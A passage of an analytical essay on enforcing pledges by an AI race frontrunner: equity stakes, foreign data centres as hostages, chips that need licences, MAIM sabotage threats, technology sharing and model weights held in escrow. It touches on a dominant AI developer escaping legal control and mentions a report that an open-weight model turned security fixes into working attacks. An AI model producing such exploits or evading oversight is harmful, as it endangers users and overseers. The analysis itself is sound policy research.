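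However, an AI company's most important assets can move without a sale. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection's shareholders still owned the company and received some of the money, but the team that had built its technology was gone. OpenAI's nonprofit might have received nothing if the company's staff had left for Microsoft in 2023. An agreement could treat a broad licence or a mass move of staff to a related company as a sale, though it could not reasonably forbid employees to resign.

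The holder needs some votes to prevent either manoeuvre. Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic cannot outvote the founders, and the Class N shares in its benefit fund carry no votes. A holder without votes may also wait indefinitely for money, because a company can keep its profits instead of paying dividends. A short list of vetoes, a minimum dividend once profits are very large and the right to sell its shares would be enough. Someone who does not sit on the company's board should exercise the vetoes. The holder does not need general control, which would let it extract favours from an honest company.

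### Shares and the courts

Shares are in one respect easier to seize than a mine or a data centre. A Delaware judge can order a company registered there to cancel some shares and issue new ones to the holder, and nobody has to enter a building or persuade engineers to cooperate. An economically dominant company could fight the order for years, but it would still depend on the same courts to protect its patents and contracts.

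The company might be able to change the law or choose different courts. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. In March 2025, with other companies considering a similar move, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners. The state's supreme court restored Musk's pay later that year. A stake agreement should therefore fix the governing law and require the holder's consent before the company moves, although a legislature could still change that law.

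Vetoes, fixed percentages and rights over successor companies all depend on the company obeying court orders. A winner with a decisive advantage could ignore the share register or run its AI systems outside the company. The holder might then still own 20% of the company on paper, but the company would have nothing of value left.

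## Computing hardware under another country's control: data centres abroad and chips that need a licence

A developer that won the AI race and ignored its shareholders' rights would still need hardware to run its AI systems. If some of that hardware were in another country, that country's government could switch it off without a ruling from a Delaware court. A leading developer could therefore guarantee a pledge by building data centres abroad and agreeing that the host government may close them if the developer breaks the pledge. American companies are already planning very large sites in the Gulf, but they chose the region for its energy and money and have attached no pledge to the hardware.

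### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Under the terms set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the campus and American companies will help to run it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power, and the UAE promised strict measures to keep the technology from anyone else.

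Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return it gained access to Nvidia's AI chips.

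The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, still put its working capacity at zero on 18 November 2026. It projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in early 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI will use them. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says the work is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

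That war has already damaged data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services sites on 1 March 2026, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in response to an American military operation. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

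Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in April. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials have since been revising the campus plan and will probably spread the later phases across the country. They are considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

### What a host could do after a breach

If G42 owns the chips, OpenAI would lose only the use of them when the host country closed the site. That could still deter a breach, because AI developers rent most of their computing power and would find it difficult to replace a large site at short notice.

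Losing the Abu Dhabi site, however, would deprive OpenAI of only a small share of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that its total had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it would have the equivalent of 6.8 million at the end of 2026, and the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, equal to about 253,000 H100s, would be under 4% of the total. The full gigawatt would be about 7% two years after the estimate. Both shares would be smaller if OpenAI did not use the whole site.

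The host could take over the site but might struggle to run it without the American partners, as France struggled to run the Ruhr's mines without German workers. The chips would be easier to repurpose than a mine, though, since almost any AI developer would want them.

Cutting the power would be much simpler. The host needs no foreign engineers for it, can start with part of the site and can reconnect the supply once the developer complies. The host also gains nothing directly from a cut, so it is less tempted to abuse this option. Its main loss would be the business of a very large customer. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

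The third option is to use the courts. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, but the operator's home government can also claim authority over its own companies abroad, and the two claims often overlap. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by value. Its data end in 2024, before the Gulf deals. A Gulf court might order an American operator to stop serving a developer while Washington ordered it to continue. In the short run, the government that controlled the power supply would probably prevail, whatever the legal position.

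The host's willingness is more doubtful. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing in November 2026 whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A government whose funds own part of OpenAI would lose money by punishing it. The UAE also depends on Washington for chips and protection, and American troops are stationed at an air base near the Stargate site. The UAE could therefore keep control of a site if OpenAI alone opposed it, but hardly if the United States did. The campus would be close to worthless as security for a pledge by the American government.

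A foreign site may also be lost even if no one breaks a promise. If a third country has a 20% chance of destroying it, an honest developer bears that risk, and a developer planning a breach has less to lose. A host that would otherwise close the site after 70% of breaches could then do so after only 56%, because 20% of the time there would be nothing left to close. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

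### How quickly the hostage shrinks

Suppose a frontrunner has put 40% of its computing power in one foreign site and pledged to keep certain safety rules. If it goes on building elsewhere and its total capacity doubles every D months, the site's share after t months is

40% × 2^(−t/D).

Nine months is a reasonable value for D. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers only new chips, but *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

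The harm from closing the site depends on how fast the developer can replace the lost computing power, as well as on the share lost. A leading developer that loses a share x of its computing power, and keeps building at its usual pace, needs D × log₂(1/(1 − x)) months to recover, where D is the number of months its computing power usually takes to double.

| Months after the site opens | Site's share of the leader's computing power | Setback if the host closes it |
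|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.6 months |
| 9 | 20% | 2.9 months |
| 18 | 10% | 1.4 months |
| 24 | 6.3% | 0.8 months |
| 36 | 2.5% | 0.3 months |

For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, whose capacity doubled about every six months, the 40% would fall to 2.5% within two years. Stargate UAE, once finished, would make up 7% of OpenAI's total capacity, and losing it would set the company back about three weeks.

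In a close race, a six-month delay could easily decide who wins, so a new site holding 40% of a leader's hardware would be serious security for a promise about conduct during the race. After the race, the same delay matters far less because no rival is close enough to exploit it. The site is therefore wrong-way collateral for a pledge to share the winnings, losing value as security by the time the pledge falls due, even if its share of the leader's hardware never falls.

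The leader can keep the share at 40% only by sending 40% of all its new hardware to the host. If it starts with 100 units of computing power, it will have about 635 after two years, and the foreign site must grow from 40 units to 254, which few leaders would accept. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so all other countries together have received less than a fifth. As with a cash deposit, a missed top-up should count as a breach, because without top-ups the share held abroad will halve within nine months.

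The developer also chooses what work to do at a data centre abroad. Training a new model can happen almost anywhere, so a developer that expected trouble would keep its most advanced research at home and leave the host with regional chatbot traffic, which is best handled near the users. If the host closed the site, the developer would lose customers and revenue, but its progress would slow very little. The agreement would therefore have to specify the workload as well as the number of chips, and inspectors would need to check it.

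### A host that wants to keep the site

A host might also seize a site from a developer that had kept its word, which is the expropriation hazard on a national scale. Economists have studied it mostly in oil and mining. Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, describes a company that pays for a factory, after which the government can either tax it or take it. Let Y be the factory's future profit, t the tax rate and a the government's efficiency as an operator, where 1 means that it would do as well as the company. Seizure brings political benefits B, such as popularity and jobs for supporters, and political costs C, such as lost investment and foreign retaliation. The government seizes the factory if

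aY + B − C > tY.

Suppose a data centre will earn $10 billion and pay 20% of it in tax. If the government seized it, the centre would earn only half as much, $5 billion, and the political costs of seizure would exceed the benefits by $2.5 billion. Seizure would then be worth $2.5 billion and taxation only $2 billion, so the government would seize the centre. At a tax rate of 30%, taxation would bring in $3 billion and the government would not seize it. Low taxes, which governments offer to attract investors, therefore make seizure more likely. In the 1990s Shell negotiated very favourable terms for a gas project on the Russian island of Sakhalin. After a series of disputes, the state-controlled company Gazprom acquired the project's assets below their market value.

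Mexico's oil industry illustrates both sides of the inequality. Foreign companies were safe through the upheavals of 1911 to 1929 because the government taxed them heavily, couldn't run the oilfields itself and feared American retaliation. In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated all the foreign companies. *Denying the Temptation to GRAB* (Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser, 2010) points out that Mexico still celebrates the anniversary.

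Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser assume that the chance of seizure rises with how much the company stands to lose. In one of their examples, with the figures scaled up here, each billion dollars of profit adds ten percentage points to that chance. A company that makes $8 billion then faces an 80% risk and expects to keep $1.6 billion. If it voluntarily gives the government $3 billion, it has $5 billion at a 50% risk and expects to keep $2.5 billion. Similarly, an AI site whose value rises as its owner pulls ahead would become more tempting to seize.

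Investors can also build in stages, so that a government that seizes the first plant loses the later ones. Chip shipments to the UAE already work this way, since reported export agreements seem to allow about 100,000 advanced chips a year. Investors can also install machinery that needs spare parts from abroad. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth several million dollars from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and found after moving it to Chechnya that someone had locked it remotely. A data centre that stops working without its owner's software would likewise be of little use to a government that seized it, though the host could still cut its power.

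Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser also suggest that the host post a bond with an impartial organisation abroad. One bond can cover many investors, because a government rarely seizes everything at once. If ten companies each have $1 billion at stake, a bond of $3 billion might be enough. The Emirati money in Stargate's American data centres is already a rough equivalent of such a bond, but the United States, which holds it, is not impartial.

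Most of these defences also deter rightful seizure, which is a drawback when the site is supposed to be a hostage. Suppose they cut the chance that the host seizes an honest developer's site from 30% to 10%, but also cut the chance that it seizes the site after a real breach from 90% to 40%. The difference between these chances, which deters cheating, falls from 60 percentage points to 30. A host's bond avoids this problem if the host forfeits it only when arbitrators find that the developer had kept its pledge. Pressure from the developer's home government doesn't avoid it, since that government will tend to support the developer whether or not it kept its pledge.

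### Chips that need a licence

A holder without territory could still switch off a leader's hardware if the chips needed its regular permission to run. Governments already license chip sales, but this is a weaker power because a chip keeps working once the buyer has it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used its control over exports to keep Chinese rare earths flowing. China also had a hostage, because it makes 93% of the world's magnets and could withhold materials that American arms manufacturers need. American leverage is also declining because Beijing increasingly requires its companies to use Chinese chips.

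Control over chip sales has one advantage over hosting a data centre, which is that new hardware soon makes up most of the total when capacity grows fast. If capacity normally doubles every nine months, a leader cut off from new chips for nine months ends up with half of what it would have had, and after two years with about 16%. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, chiefly Taiwan and the Netherlands, could therefore impose a heavier loss on an American frontrunner than any Gulf host could. But they would be defying the United States, which Taiwan relies on for its defence.

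A licence requirement built into the chip would cover both old and new hardware. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed firmware that would let an AI chip do a set amount of work and then require a new licence from a regulator. RAND, an American research institute, published a similar idea that year. Petrie and several colleagues later outlined a broader design, in which a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would enforce rules that states had agreed on.

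Companies have built some of the technology for chips that need a licence to run. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers could unlock by buying a licence. Nvidia's recent chips can prove to a remote computer that they are running approved software, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed optional software for checking where its chips are. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable those in Taiwan if China invaded. But no leading AI chip is publicly known to stop working unless a foreign government renews its licence. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would impose the much weaker requirement that exported chips have a way to verify their location.

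A licence would make forfeiture nearly automatic, because the issuer only has to withhold the next one. If each licence lasts 90 days and a breach is discovered on day 30, the developer can keep computing for another 60 days. Shorter licences reduce that delay but give the issuer more chances to wrongly refuse an honest developer, through error or malice. If the risk of wrongful refusal is 1% at each renewal, the chance of at least one shutdown a year is 11% with monthly licences and 41% with weekly ones.

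Several countries could share the licensing decision. Suppose five vote on each renewal, and the chips stop only if at least three refuse. Each country would refuse after 70% of breaches, and 10% of the time when the developer had behaved. If they judge independently, a majority refuses after 84% of breaches, but less than 1% of the time when there was none. The gap between the two rates grows from 60 percentage points to 83, so a hostage of the same value deters much more. The improvement disappears if one powerful country can pressure all five.

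Getting states to accept the arrangement is the harder problem, because a rival that can refuse a licence after a broken pledge can also refuse one at the start of a war. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Governments that worry about hidden kill switches are unlikely to welcome chips that openly require a licence, unless each side's chips depend on the other's consent or neutral countries issue the licences.

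An economically dominant company would stay bound for as long as it bought licensed chips, perhaps for several years, since advanced chip factories take a long time to build. But the issuers might hesitate to refuse licences if hospitals and power grids had come to run on the same hardware. Once the winner could get new chips that need no licence, the licensed share of its computing power would also shrink, as the share at a foreign site would. If its capacity doubled every nine months, that share would fall from 100% to about 16% in two years. A winner with a decisive advantage would hardly need to wait, because it could force the issuers to sign the licences.

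### Data centres exposed to attack

Rival states could also threaten to destroy each other's hardware, without relying on a host country or a licence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

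Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state is about to gain AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might fail to control, its rivals' survival is at risk either way, so they will prefer to sabotage the project first. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb the sites if nothing else worked. A government that expects this has little reason to try to build such AI. The three believe that the world is already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

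An ordinary hostage is lost after a breach, but here the threatened state has to act before its rival has won, like the declining state in Powell's model. Suppose the state would lose 100 on some scale if it were dominated, and sees a 30% chance of this if it does nothing. An attack with a 60% chance of stopping the rival prevents an expected loss of 18. The state attacks if it expects to lose less than that, say 10, through retaliation and other consequences. If the rival moves its hardware underground and the attack's chance of success drops to 20%, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 6. That is less than the 10 the state expects to lose by attacking, so the threat is no longer believable.

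The Iranian strikes give the theory some support, since cheap drones put large data centres out of action and the disruption lasted for months. But Iran was already at war and hit sites in the Gulf, whereas stopping a leading American developer would mean attacking the United States, which has nuclear weapons. Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned of escalation within days of the proposal. Under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, over a danger that may never arrive. Supporters reply that covert sabotage comes well before bombing, and that a state facing permanent subjection might run large risks to avoid it.

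Critics also doubt that a rival would know when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal's trigger was too vague and might come too late. The main warning sign is AI that improves itself with little human help, which could happen inside a few buildings over several months. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot see. A state might then miss the real danger or bomb a harmless project. Defenders point out that projects of this size employ many people and use a lot of electricity, so spies and satellites would detect something. They add that nuclear deterrence survived decades of ambiguity about where the limits lay. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering the critics in September 2025, argued that deterrence was still better than the alternatives. That may be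 true, but it is an argument for making the threat more reliable and does not show that the threat would work.

An attacker would also have to destroy about 60% of a leader's computing power to set it back by a year, according to the formula for a closed site, if the leader can keep building at its usual pace. Destroying 20% would set it back by less than three months. Trained models and research results could survive in copies elsewhere, so the leader would not have to start again. Attackers could cause a longer delay by hitting power plants or chip factories as well, but that would look much more like general war.

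States could try to preserve the threat by agreeing to keep their data centres easy to hit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their defences against each other's missiles. Thirty years later the United States left the treaty lawfully, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted to build defences. A leading AI state could also leave such an agreement lawfully. The UAE's plans for mountain sites show that governments may have good reasons to protect their data centres that are unrelated to a rival's threat.

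MAIM fits some pledges much better than others. A government might sabotage a rival state's bid for domination, but nobody would bomb a data centre over a company's failure to share its profits. While a company is only economically dominant, its own government can sue it or cut off its electricity at far lower risk. The threat of sabotage can deter a state from seeking domination as long as its hardware is exposed. It no longer works once that state's AI can stop missiles and cyberattacks, or has helped it build spare capacity that its rivals can't find.

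## Technology handed to rivals in advance: Stafford and Trager's model and model weights in escrow

A frontrunner could back a pledge by giving rivals some of its technology while the race is still on, because even a winner that can defend its data centres against missiles cannot make its rivals forget what they have learned. The frontrunner could hand over the knowledge outright, or leave a copy of its best AI system with a third party, who would give it to the rivals only if the frontrunner broke the pledge.

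### A leader, a laggard and a shared risk

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model the outright transfer of technology to rivals. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear know-how with countries that give up nuclear weapons.

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states, a leader and a laggard, compete over many rounds. Each has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. In every round, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. They split the benefits of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefits of knowledge only it has. Some future discovery will be transformative AI, but nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. The state that gets there first receives a prize in every later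 round, while the other suffers a loss.

The leader can also give the laggard some of its knowledge. Because the leader has already tried out the technology, the laggard can use it without repeating the leader's accidents.

In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

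### Why the leader cannot just pay

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race does not work. The laggard can take a single payment and carry on racing. A promise of regular payments is time-inconsistent, because the leader has little reason to keep paying once the laggard has dropped out.

Suppose the gap widens by one step a year while the laggard stands still, and that a laggard five steps behind would no longer race. Once the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying without consequence. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research at four steps, while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay at four steps, because the money would not keep the laggard out of the race. So the laggard must resume at three, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment.

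Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, because even a laggard close to the point of no hope can expect many more years of money. Payment sometimes works where sharing fails. Sharing does better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. With sharing, the leader's discoveries no longer widen the gap, and the laggard can expect a long supply of technology. If the breakthrough is close, the laggard can expect less technology and has more reason to race.

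### Neither too wide nor too narrow

Solving the full model takes a computer, but a simplified version gives the main condition. Let w be the laggard's chance of winning if the race resumes, and S the difference between winning and losing it. Let B be what the leader would gain by keeping its technology to itself, and F the harm it would suffer from the laggard's accidents in a race. The leader goes on sharing if wS + F > B. Let C be what the laggard saves by accepting technology instead of paying for its own research and accidents. It stays out of the race if C > wS. The deal therefore holds only if

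B − F < wS < C.

The laggard must be enough of a threat to make the leader share, but not so strong that it would rather try to win. If S is $1,000 billion, B is $250 billion, F is $50 billion and C is $300 billion, the threat, wS, must be between $200 billion and $300 billion.

| Leader's head start | Laggard's chance of winning a race | wS | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 40% | $400 billion | The laggard races |
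| 2 steps | 25% | $250 billion | Both keep the deal |
| 3 steps | 15% | $150 billion | The leader stops sharing |

Surprisingly, lower stakes can make a deal harder. If S were $300 billion, the leader's expected loss would be only $150 billion even if the laggard had drawn level, so the leader would never share.

Stafford and Trager work through a case in which the full model behaves the same way. Research succeeds 40% of the time, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and in every round after that the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. Only a gap of two units supports a deal, and if the loser loses 1 a round instead of 4, no gap supports one.

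If the laggard's accidents would harm the leader more than sharing would, the leader will share however far ahead it is. If ordinary advances are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without any deal. But if they are worth a great deal, the leader won't share and the laggard won't give up, whatever the gap between them, because the leader wants to keep its advances and the laggard wants its own. Commercial AI may be close to that extreme.

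*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Stafford and Trager measure the gap between rivals in discoveries, and nobody knows how to convert discoveries into months, so we can't tell from their model whether a seven-month gap is too wide, too narrow or about right.

Cheating is a less serious obstacle than it first appears, since deals survive for some parameter values in two extensions of the model that allow it. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, though an accident would reveal it. In the other, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the deal requires it to hand over one unit on a fixed schedule. However, an unlucky leader may have nothing new to give when a handover is due, and the laggard cannot tell whether it is withholding a discovery. Each extension also lets only one side hide something,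 whereas real rivals would both have something to hide.

### The rival's power in place of a hostage

None of this involves a hostage in the strict sense. The leader deposits no asset, nobody seizes or destroys anything after a breach, and the laggard keeps whatever it has already received. The prospect of a race after a breach deters the leader, because sharing keeps the laggard close enough to make that race damaging for the leader.

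The laggard's threat to resume research is also easier to believe than King Stephen's threat to kill William Marshal. Stephen had nothing to gain by killing him, but a laggard that no longer receives technology may well want to resume research anyway.

However, the guarantee ends with the breakthrough. The leader does not share its final discovery, and after that neither state has another move. The deal therefore secures the leader's conduct only until it wins, and does not make it share the prize afterward. The laggard accepts from the start that it will lose, because racing would be worse.

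The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, Stafford and Trager's historical case, has a similar weakness. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries rejected a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Some had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final treaty promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy.

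About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The technology bargain is probably only part of the reason the others have held back, since many of them rely on American protection. In some studies, countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb, although signing the treaty makes this less likely. India, which never signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most suppliers then began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements.

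The nuclear powers also promised to work towards giving up their own weapons, but with no deadline, and all five still have them. The other signatories could punish a supplier that withheld reactors by restarting a weapons programme, but most could do little to make the nuclear powers disarm.

### A copy of the winner's system

Model weights held in escrow are closer to a true hostage. The frontrunner would give a copy of its best system to a keeper, who would release it to named rivals if arbitrators found a breach. The frontrunner would still have its own copy, so the penalty would be losing its monopoly.

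Software makers have long used a similar arrangement, leaving their source code with an escrow agent so that customers can keep a program running if its maker goes bankrupt. *What is AI escrow?*, published by Codekeeper, which sells the service, extends the idea to model weights, training data and settings. The agent releases them if the supplier fails, drops the product or changes its terms so much that the customer's system stops working. The winner of an AI race would care far more about keeping its monopoly than a bankrupt supplier does, so the threat of releasing its weights might deter it from breaking its pledges.

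The closest proposal for AI is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a joint project of nine founding countries, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI.

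This arrangement withholds the system from a country that defects, whereas an escrow would give it to that country's rivals. Withholding is safer, but it works only while every usable copy stays locked. A model has to be unlocked to run, and the project would keep half of its data centres in the United States. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt a model during training, so that it could run only on hardware approved by an outside body. Several parties could share control over that approval. The arrangement would then depend on tamper-resistant chips, much as chip licensing does.

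The release rule could work like the one for restoring sanctions in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions then returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025. A similar rule for weights would spare the keeper from having to decide on a release, which the winner might bully it into refusing. But unlike sanctions, a release cannot be reversed if the complaint proves unfounded, and the keeper can carry out the threat only once.

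### How quickly a deposit goes out of date

The gap between the best closed models and those that anyone can download gives an idea of how long a deposit would stay valuable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap on a common index. The leading downloadable model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because Kimi had stayed the same, and a deposited model would fall behind in the same way.

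Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On either estimate, a frontrunner that put its best public model in escrow today would be threatening to release something its rivals could match for free by the spring.

If rivals are L months behind the leader and the deposit is a months old, its release moves them forward by L − a months. If a is larger than L, the release doesn't help them. The table assumes steady progress.

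| Age of the deposit | Rivals 3 months behind | Rivals 7 months behind | Rivals 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months gained | 6 months gained | 23 months gained |
| 3 months | Nothing | 4 months gained | 21 months gained |
| 6 months | Nothing | 1 month gained | 18 months gained |

The frontrunner's lead is short today, so it would have to update the deposited weights every month for their release to be much of a penalty. But the penalty grows with the lead. A winner two years ahead would lose far more from the release of a recent model than a frontrunner three months ahead, so up-to-date weights are the opposite of wrong-way collateral.

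The deposited weights are difficult to keep up to date. A missed renewal, like a missed top-up, should count as a breach and trigger the release of the last deposit. Even then, that deposit might not include a sudden breakthrough. The leader might also deposit the model it sells and keep a better one for itself. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The keeper could check that a deposited file gives the same answers as the public product, but inspectors would have to account for most of the leader's computing power to rule out a secret model.

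Releasing the weights would probably narrow a lead without closing it. Rivals would also need enough chips to run the model. If the leader had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies, and it would still have the staff and methods to build the next model.

### Theft, misuse and a faster race

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a country that stole a leading model's weights could wipe out years of its rival's advantage and make the race worse. Dividing the key among several keepers helps, as sharing the licensing decision does for chips, but a flaw in software they all use would defeat the scheme.

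The keeper of escrowed model weights could expropriate them without the owner ever finding out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A keeper who spent gold held as collateral, by contrast, would eventually have to explain where it went. Rivals who would receive the weights if the developer broke its pledge also have a strong reason to allege a breach, so they should have no vote on whether one has occurred.

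Once the weights are out, the developer has little control over how people use them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites reports of military use of Meta's downloadable models, although the licence prohibited it. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that GLM-5.3, another downloadable model, had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. A system powerful enough to win the race could do much more damage.

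The threat to release the weights is weaker if release would endanger the public, because a responsible keeper will hesitate and the winner will expect that. Releasing the weights to a few governments instead of everyone would limit the danger, but those governments would have a dangerous system they did not build and might not know how to control.

A release could also speed up the race by letting several rivals catch up at once, just when the leader most needs time for safety work. Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may not wait, in which case helping it could do less harm, or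 even some good.

### Can states believe an offer to share?

A rival state has less reason to attack American AI projects if it trusts Washington not to use a decisive advantage against it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could earn that trust.

In their model, the American government may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Spending heavily beforehand to show goodwill does not help. An aggressive government would gladly do the same, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but, as in the trust game, it has to match what the government would gain by breaking it, which here is the gain from domination. Both kinds of government would accept such a penalty, so the rival learns nothing about their intentions when they accept it. The government that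 made the promise may also lose an election or change its mind once it has the power to dominate.

Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising penalties, although a country made rich by AI might not mind losing the deposit, or might take it back by force. A fixed return date would also let the United States wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. They suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures, and letting the keeper destroy the deposit as soon as an attack begins. A deposit held for a set period after a breakthrough would at least give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

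The promise may not have to be fully believable, though. Suppose a rival state would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 30 if it started a war to prevent that. It thinks there is a 50% chance that decisive AI is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first and a 90% chance that Washington would then use it for domination. Its expected loss from waiting is 36, more than the 30 it would lose in a war, so it attacks. If a mixture of treaties, inspections and deposits lowers the estimated chance of domination from 90% to 70%, the expected loss falls to 28 and the rival waits. This seems to me the best argument for imperfect guarantees between states, although such guarantees would secure peace only during the race and would not ensure that the winner behaves well afterwards.

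Offers to share benefits run into the same problem. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Washington might offer other countries money, medical technology, or monitored access to models one to three generations old. It could withdraw most of these whenever it liked, so they are safe to offer but poor guarantees. Stafford and Trager likewise treat access to a system without the knowledge behind it as a form of payment, so a deal based on it can break down just as one based on cash can. A country that gets its AI through an American service falls further behind in its ability to build its own.

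China would probably want some real power before it gave up its most advanced AI work. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated. That would preserve China's threat to restart, but a halted programme becomes outdated much as a deposited model does, unless the United States keeps supplying it with new knowledge.

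### The case for sharing early

A rival keeps what it has already learned even if the winner's goodwill later fades, without needing a court to award it or an escrow keeper to defend it. Early sharing can also spare countries from repeating one another's accidents, and it gives a frightened rival something to lose by attacking.

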